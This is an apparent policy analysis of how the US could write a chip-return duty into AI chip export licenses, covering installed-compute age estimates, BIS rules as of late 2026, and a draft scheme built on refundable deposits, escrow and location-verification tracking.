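Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, which means it doubles every nine months. Suppose that this pace had always held and that nobody had ever retired a chip. The total installed computing power would then double every nine months too, and the part over three years old would simply be whatever existed three years ago:

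36 months ÷ 9 = 4 doublings, so 1 ÷ 2⁴ = 1/16, or about 6 percent

60 months ÷ 9 = 6.7 doublings, so 1 ÷ 2^6.7 = about 1 percent

An earlier return date would cover more computing power but cost the owner more. Zeoli gives the example of an H100 bought in late 2023 for $40,000, including its share of the server and network. After running costs, it earns $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, then about $12,000 a year until the sixth. The table compares the income the owner would lose with the share of the world's computing power that would be past the return date.

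| Return due after | Computing power older than that | Six-year income the owner loses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 40% | 68% |
| 2 years | 16% | 50% |
| 3 years | 6% | 36% |
| 4 years | 2% | 24% |
| 5 years | 1% | 12% |

If every owner in the world obeyed a three-year rule, installed computing power would be only 6 percent smaller than without it. Each owner would give up $36,000 of income per chip, nearly as much as it paid for the chip. A five-year rule would be much easier to win support for but would achieve almost nothing.

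Spent fuel accumulates differently from AI chips. A reactor discharges about the same amount every year, so most of the accumulated fuel is old. At Bushehr, nearly two-thirds of the stock has been out of the reactor for more than five years, so Russia could still collect most of it. If a government waited until chips were five years old to collect them, it could collect about a hundredth of the total computing power.

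The 6 percent estimate depends on assumptions about growth. Epoch AI puts growth in 2023 at roughly sixfold, which would reduce the share of computing power over three years old to about 3 percent as of mid-2026. Slower growth from now on would raise that share. If the doubling time rose to 18 months and stayed there, 25 percent of computing power would eventually be over three years old and 10 percent over five. Epoch AI sees some signs of a slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

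Counting chips instead of computing power also makes the stock look older, because one new chip has as much computing power as several old ones. A three-year rule could therefore involve shipping and checking many machines to recover that 6 percent.

### Old chips with new algorithms

Even a small share of the world's AI chips provides a lot of computing power. The total stock in January 2026 was equivalent to 15 million H100s, counting all kinds of chips by performance, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Six percent of that is about 900,000 H100 equivalents, more than the roughly 700,000 that Epoch AI attributes to the New Carlisle data center, which Amazon runs for Anthropic.

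Even 1 percent, or 150,000 H100 equivalents, could train a very large model if somebody gathered it in one place. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training might use 40 percent of that. Grok 4, one of the largest training runs on record, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (150,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 8.3 million seconds, or about three months

The oldest chips are scattered over many sites, but training needs fast connections between chips. Answering users' questions does not, since each request is largely independent of the others. Operators can therefore use small groups of old chips to serve or monitor a great many people without gathering the chips in one place.

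Better algorithms also let the same chip do more each year. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by between 9 and 900 times a year, depending on the level. Cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins explain part of that fall, so it overstates what a given chip gains. If algorithms accounted for only a threefold improvement a year, a chip would do 27 times as much useful work after three years. The 6 percent of computing power that comes from chips over three years old would then do about 1.7 times as much work as the world's entire stock could with the algorithms of three years earlier.

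Old chips won't get the full benefit, because a large model has to be spread over more of them and programmers write new software for new hardware first. The A100s in Delta, for example, have 40 GB of memory each, while the H100s have 96 GB. The improvement is probably still large. According to HardverFokusz.hu, the investor Gavin Baker thinks more efficient models are making older chips more valuable, which would also make their owners less willing to part with them.

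How much this strengthens the case for late return depends on what the government fears. If it fears that a rival will build the most advanced models, the old chips' share of the total matters most, and better algorithms don't change that share because they speed up the new chips as well. If it fears a particular use, such as mass surveillance, what matters is whether the old chips are enough for the job, and each year of better algorithms makes that more likely. But an owner that returned its oldest 6 percent could still use the other 94 percent for the same job.

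The exception is an owner that has stopped receiving new chips. Three years after a cut-off, all its chips are over three years old, so even a late return date would cover its whole stock. But the supplier would have no further deliveries to withhold to enforce the return.

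## How a return duty could be written into an AI chip export license

None of the license conditions BIS has published for AI chips requires anyone to return a chip. But several continue to apply after delivery, and separate US rules on temporary exports set deadlines for returning goods. BIS could build most of a return duty from these provisions. It would still have to give holders of working chips a reason to return them, and the existing rules help much less with that.

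### The rules in December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets its most detailed conditions for sales to China. Until January 2026, it normally refused licenses for advanced chips going there. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed this for Nvidia's H200 (an improved H100) and other chips of similar or lower performance. BIS now decides each application individually if the chips go directly from the United States to users in China or Macau and the exporter certifies nine things.

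| What the exporter certifies | Period it concerns |
|---|---|
| How many of the chips it has sold in the United States, and their specifications | Before delivery |
| American customers will face no delays, and no factory capacity will be diverted from them | Before delivery |
| China and Macau will get at most half as much computing power from the chip as American customers have | Before delivery |
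| No military, intelligence or weapons use, and no remote access for banned users | After delivery |
| The buyer has procedures for checking its own customers | After delivery |
| The names of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places | Before delivery |
| Cloud companies will not pass on models trained on the chips to undisclosed users | After delivery |
| How the buyer will physically secure the chips | After delivery |
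| An independent American laboratory will test every shipment, at least by sampling | Before delivery |

A license that still applies once a chip is in the buyer's data center would therefore not be new. But a buyer that meets all nine conditions may keep the chips for as long as they last.

On 31 May, BIS confirmed that sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need a license wherever the subsidiary is, according to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026). Officials disagreed about whether the rules had ever allowed these sales without a license.

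The rule that took effect on 19 November made two larger changes. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that suppliers now need a license for any data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of computing power. That is roughly 760 H100s, at about 15,800 units each. Exporters also need a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, though American companies there are exempt if they file monthly reports.

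Morrison Foerster's list of the November changes includes no change to the H200 policy and no duty to return chips, so the January conditions apparently still apply. BIS is taking comments on the new rule until 19 January 2027, so the rule could change.

The license requirement for the five countries matters most for a return duty because BIS now has a license in which to write one. In May 2025, BIS announced that it would stop enforcing its worldwide license requirement (Flanagan, Strosnider and colleagues, 2026, *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy*). After that, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could generally buy advanced chips without a license, so BIS had no document to which it could add a return condition.

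### Goods that already have to come home

License Exception TMP lets companies send goods abroad temporarily without applying for a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.9 Temporary imports, exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) (TMP)* requires most such goods to come back as soon as practicable, and within a year at the latest.

An exporter that wants to leave them abroad can apply for a license to sell them there, use a license it already holds for the same goods and customer, or ask for more time at least 90 days before the year is up. BIS can extend the stay to four years from the original shipment. After that, the exporter needs a license for a permanent export. TMP sets a deadline and requires the exporter to act before then, whereas Article 5 of the Russian-Iranian agreement does neither.

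TMP works largely because the exporter usually still controls the goods. A company that takes equipment to a trade fair, for example, must keep ownership and "effective control" of it. The exception excludes goods that a customer has already ordered and goods intended for lease or rental abroad, so it can't cover an AI chip in use in a customer's data center.

These rules already require the return of a few AI chips. As of July 2026, according to eCFR's *§ 740.2 Restrictions on all License Exceptions*, exporters could use TMP, the license exception for temporary exports, for advanced chips in restricted destinations only for inspection, testing, calibration and repair. A chip sent abroad for repair had to be returned within a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security also has an exception for replacing parts one for one, and companies that take repair kits abroad under TMP must bring back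 the defective parts. A license for new chips could similarly require the return of old chips in exchange, even if they still work.

Leases of military equipment are a closer model, because the borrower has full use of the goods. Under the Arms Export Control Act, the president can lease equipment from Pentagon stocks to a foreign government for up to five years and can demand it back at any time. The borrower pays for depreciation and for replacing anything it loses. But the United States collects that money afterwards, from a government that probably wants to stay on good terms with Washington. A data center company that has sold its chips to smugglers may be unable to pay.

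### A draft duty

The terms below combine these models with the trigger proposed earlier, a fixed date or the chip's earlier failure or disposal.

| Term | Draft |
|---|---|
| Who must comply | The exporter, the buyer and anyone who later holds the chip |
| Register | The exporter gives BIS each chip's serial number and location before shipment |
| Due date | Five years after delivery, or 60 days after the chip fails or leaves its approved site, if that is earlier |
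| Ownership | The buyer owns the chip until the exporter receives it, and no lender's claim takes priority over its return |
| Payment | The exporter pays the freight and refunds the deposit, with any agreed payment on top |
| Return or destruction | The holder sends the chip to the exporter's depot or destroys it in front of an approved inspector |
| Proof | The depot or inspector checks the identity of every chip and reports to BIS within 30 days |
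| Extension | The holder may apply 90 days before the due date, and the deposit stays in place |
| Penalty | The holder loses the deposit for each missing chip and gets no new licenses until it accounts for them all |

The exporter should bear the main duty because it is usually within reach of American courts. Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS can fine a violator up to twice the value of the transaction. The exporter would want to pass that risk on to the buyer by contract, and might become choosier about its customers.

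Later owners are harder to hold to a return duty, because a contract between Nvidia and a Malaysian company does not bind someone who buys the servers at a bankruptcy sale. BIS would therefore need to put the duty in its regulations as well as in each license. The November rule is a useful precedent because, according to Morrison Foerster, it covers some changes in how a chip is used even if the current holder had no part in the original sale. BIS can't easily fine a foreign holder with no American business, but it can put the holder on the Entity List, which cuts it off from controlled American goods.

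Five years is long enough for most lenders to get their money back before the chip has to be returned. But a return at five years would recover little, since only about 1 percent of the world's computing power would be that old. An earlier date would recover more but would require a larger deposit.

Holders should be allowed to destroy chips instead of returning them, which is impossible for plutonium but easy for a chip. Destruction spares the exporter from shipping and storing old machines, and BIS needs no future government's permission to receive them. But if the exporter could resell each working chip to an approved customer for $7,500, destroying 100,000 of them would waste $750 million.

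American tariffs currently favor destroying chips abroad over returning them. In January 2026 the White House put a 25 percent tariff on imports of H200-class chips. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) lists exemptions for chips going to American data centers and for repair or replacement in the United States, apparently on the assumption that a repaired chip goes back to its owner. A chip returned only to be scrapped might not qualify. If each chip were valued at $7,500, the tariff would be $1,875 per chip, or $187.5 million for 100,000 chips. The Commerce Department can approve further exemptions and would need to grant one for chips returned for scrapping.

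The inspector must check every chip, because a holder could otherwise hand in broken or older ones under false serial numbers and keep the good ones. The American laboratories that test H200 shipments could do this work, since they are not allowed to have a stake in the exporter or the buyer. But their current tests need to cover only a sample of each batch, which shows what a chip model can do but can't confirm that 100,000 particular chips have come back. BIS already requires unit-by-unit records for firearms exported temporarily under TMP, for which the exporter must file each gun's serial number, make, model and caliber.

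### A refundable deposit

Suppose a chip sells for $30,000 and is still worth $7,500 to its holder when it falls due. That is roughly the asking price today for an A100, six years after its launch. A holder that gets nothing for returning the chip loses $7,500 by obeying, so the deposit must be worth at least that much on the due date:

100,000 chips × $7,500 = $750 million

Smugglers may offer more than the ordinary resale price because their customers can't buy legally. If smugglers pay 50 percent more, the deposit has to be $11,250 per chip, or $1.125 billion in total.

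The buyer can put down less at the start if the money earns interest. At 4 percent a year for five years:

$7,500 ÷ 1.04⁵ = $6,164

An honest buyer gets its $7,500 back but gives up a chip worth the same amount. This leaves it as badly off as if it had paid $6,164 more for a chip it could keep, a price increase of about 21 percent.

A payment on return can replace some or all of the deposit. The holder has a reason to comply if:

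deposit + payment on return + other losses from keeping the chip ≥ the best price anyone else will pay

The other losses include future deliveries that the holder would miss. Without such losses, a deposit of $7,500 and a payment of $7,500 have the same effect on the holder's final decision. The buyer bears the cost of a deposit and may buy elsewhere, while the exporter or the government bears the cost of a payment and has to find $750 million. If they split the sum equally, the buyer's starting deposit falls to $3,082, equivalent to a 10 percent price increase, and the other side pays $375 million.

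The calculation depends on guessing a chip's resale value years in advance, and that guess can be badly wrong. Four years after the H100 launched, sellers were asking at least twice what a $7,500 deposit would have covered. BIS could require a top-up when prices rise, but by then the buyer would already have the chips. It would be safer to take a large deposit before delivery and refund part of it each year as resale prices fall.

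A large early deposit would deter a holder from selling a chip in its first year, when the chip is worth close to $30,000 and a $7,500 deposit would cover only a quarter of its value. But a deposit equal to the full price would double the cash needed to open a data center. Few buyers could afford that, though some could offer a bank guarantee instead. At an assumed fee of 2 percent a year, a $7,500 guarantee would cost $150 a year per chip. The bank would want collateral, and it couldn't rely on the chips because they have to be returned.

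Even the smaller deposit, $7,500 a chip, would give an importer a strong interest in counting its chips. The Singaporean importer Megaspeed would have had about $1 billion on deposit, including $375 million for the 50,000 chips that Nvidia's first audit did not find. If those chips were in other warehouses, the company would have had a good reason to show them to the auditors sooner.

### The ban on license fees

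The Export Control Reform Act bans any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. The Constitution also forbids taxes on exports. The *BIS License Fee Prohibition Act* (2025), a draft U.S. House bill, cites both prohibitions.

A refundable deposit is probably not a fee in the ordinary sense, because it doesn't pay for processing an application and a buyer that returns its chips gets all of it back. But "in connection with" is a broad phrase, and an exporter could argue that BIS is charging for a license if it won't grant one without the deposit.

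BIS would be in a stronger position if it never held the deposit. The buyer could pay it to a private escrow agent after BIS approved the license and before the chips shipped, and BIS would require only proof of the arrangement. The January rule already has a similar requirement, that exporters pay a private laboratory for tests before they ship. American customs also accepts bonds for some goods that enter the country temporarily for trade fairs, to ensure that they leave again. A deposit on exported chips would likewise be meant to ensure that they come back.

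Deciding who keeps a forfeited deposit is harder. If the exporter keeps it, the exporter profits when its customer loses chips. If the Treasury keeps it, opponents will call it a tax on exports, although a penalty a company can avoid by obeying its license looks different from a tax on every sale. Congress could write an exception to the statutory ban on fees, but it could not override the Constitution's ban on export taxes.

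The Trump administration has found another way to collect money from chip exports. In December 2025 the president announced that the United States would receive a 25 percent payment on sales of H200s to China. The chips have to pass through the United States for testing, and Flanagan and colleagues expect foreign-made ones to incur the new 25 percent tariff when they enter. The government therefore gets its share at import without charging for the export license. A deposit collected at import might also avoid the ban on license fees, but critics could object that the import is only a step in an export.

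### Leasing, renting and tracking

A lease would keep the exporter as the chip's owner, which would rule out Iran's argument about its fuel and simplify a court case if the holder refused to return the chip. Rent would also spread the customer's costs over time. But a lessee physically holds the chip just as a buyer does, and a dishonest one can stop paying rent and sell it, so a lease still needs a deposit. It also needs an ordinary export license, since the TMP license exception excludes goods for lease abroad.

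Renting computing power over the internet removes the need for return, because the customer never has the chip. The provider can cut off access the same day, much faster than a chip could be shipped back. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces BIS's older position to a 2009 opinion that providing computing power remotely was not an export. BIS narrowed that exemption in its November rule. By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

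Remote access is a good substitute for return when the government trusts the provider and can see who the customers are. But it doesn't prevent harm while the customer is using the chips, and a foreign government may not want its data or essential services to depend on a company that Washington can order to cut off access.

Tracking leaves the chip with the buyer but makes it harder to divert. In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that BIS set looser limits for chips with security features and tighter limits for those without. Companies in countries with a high risk of smuggling could import only 200 H100s a year without a license, down from 1,700, unless the chips had a government security certificate. The proposal includes draft regulations but no duty to return chips. Burga wanted to amend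 a license exception in the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS removed most of that rule in November, but it could apply the same idea to its new licenses.

One of the features is location verification. A secure server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply, which limits how far away the chip can be. This locates the chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles, but that is often enough to tell whether it is in Malaysia or China. Burga argues that recent chips are already capable of location verification. An owner can easily take a chip offline, but a missing reply is a warning sign. To fake the replies, the owner would probably have to extract a secret key from every chip and get the timing right for thousands of them.

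Location checks fit well with a deposit. The license could define a chip as missing if it did not respond to checks for 90 days without explanation, and the owner would then have to show it to an inspector or lose the deposit. BIS could act years before the chip was due for return, when a diverted chip is most useful. Inspectors would also have fewer sites to visit, which matters because BIS, in Burga's view, is chronically short of money and staff.

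Burga also suggests chips that need a renewable license to run at full speed. If the exporter didn't renew it, the chip would slow down or lose much of its ability to work with other chips. A license that expired on the due date would achieve most of what a return does without shipping the chips back. It would also work if the holder refused to return them, provided the holder couldn't break the lock, which is uncertain. Some of these mechanisms need years of development, and Burga would not rely on any of them in China or Russia, where a government with physical access to the chips could work on defeating them.

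For trusted buyers, a working lock on the chip would probably be better than a return duty, since it costs less and applies to every chip on the same day. Until such locks exist, a deposit with location checks seems the best available form of return duty. A duty to return chips after five years without a deposit or tracking would be little better than Article 5.

### Lost sales

A buyer that faces the equivalent of a 21 percent price increase will look at alternatives. Burga warns that broad American restrictions encourage foreign companies to design products without American components and help foreign competitors grow. BIS says that one of the US government's aims is to promote the use of American technology worldwide, so the agency would be reluctant to add a condition that drove many customers away.

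A return condition might barely reduce chip sales to China, because there may be few sales anyway. Flanagan and colleagues report that the Chinese government told several companies it would not approve H200 imports, with exceptions for cases such as university research. A duty to return chips to the United States would give Beijing another reason to refuse them, and it would recover very few chips if hardly any were imported.

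In the five newly licensed countries, some of the lost business would go to American companies, which don't need a license there and so would be exempt from a return duty written into licenses. A Malaysian cloud company would have to pay the deposit, for example, while an American competitor in Malaysia could buy the same chips without it. The United States might accept this because it can supervise American companies more easily. Malaysia would probably object, and it could respond by favoring suppliers from other countries. Extending the duty to American companies' foreign data centers would remove that objection but would meet stronger resistance in the United States.

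BIS could limit the damage by applying the duty only to large orders, or to buyers without a record of passing inspections. It could also offer a faster license or a higher limit to companies that accepted the deposit and location checks, much as Burga proposes for secure chips. The buyers that volunteered would probably be those least likely to smuggle, but BIS would then have more time to examine the others.

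### Chips already abroad

A new license condition can't require anyone to return a chip exported before BIS wrote the condition. The November rule restricts what some owners can do with such chips but lets them keep them. For data centers that already serve Chinese companies, the rule's 90-day deadline ends on 17 February 2027.

BIS could extend the return duty to chips an owner already has by making this a condition of the owner's next order. An owner that wanted 10,000 new chips might have to register all of its older ones, pay a deposit on them and accept the same return date. Because this would be a new agreement, the owner could refuse it and keep its older chips as before. Fast-growing owners would be the most likely to accept.

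BIS can't put pressure on smugglers' customers in China by withholding their legal orders, because they have none. If the United States wanted the smuggled chips back, it would have to buy them, probably through intermediaries and at whatever price the holders asked. Paying people who broke its rules could also encourage them to smuggle more. The Department of Energy had a similar worry about Kazakhstan's uranium, but Kazakhstan had one stock to sell and no means of getting more, whereas a smuggler could use the money to buy newer chips.
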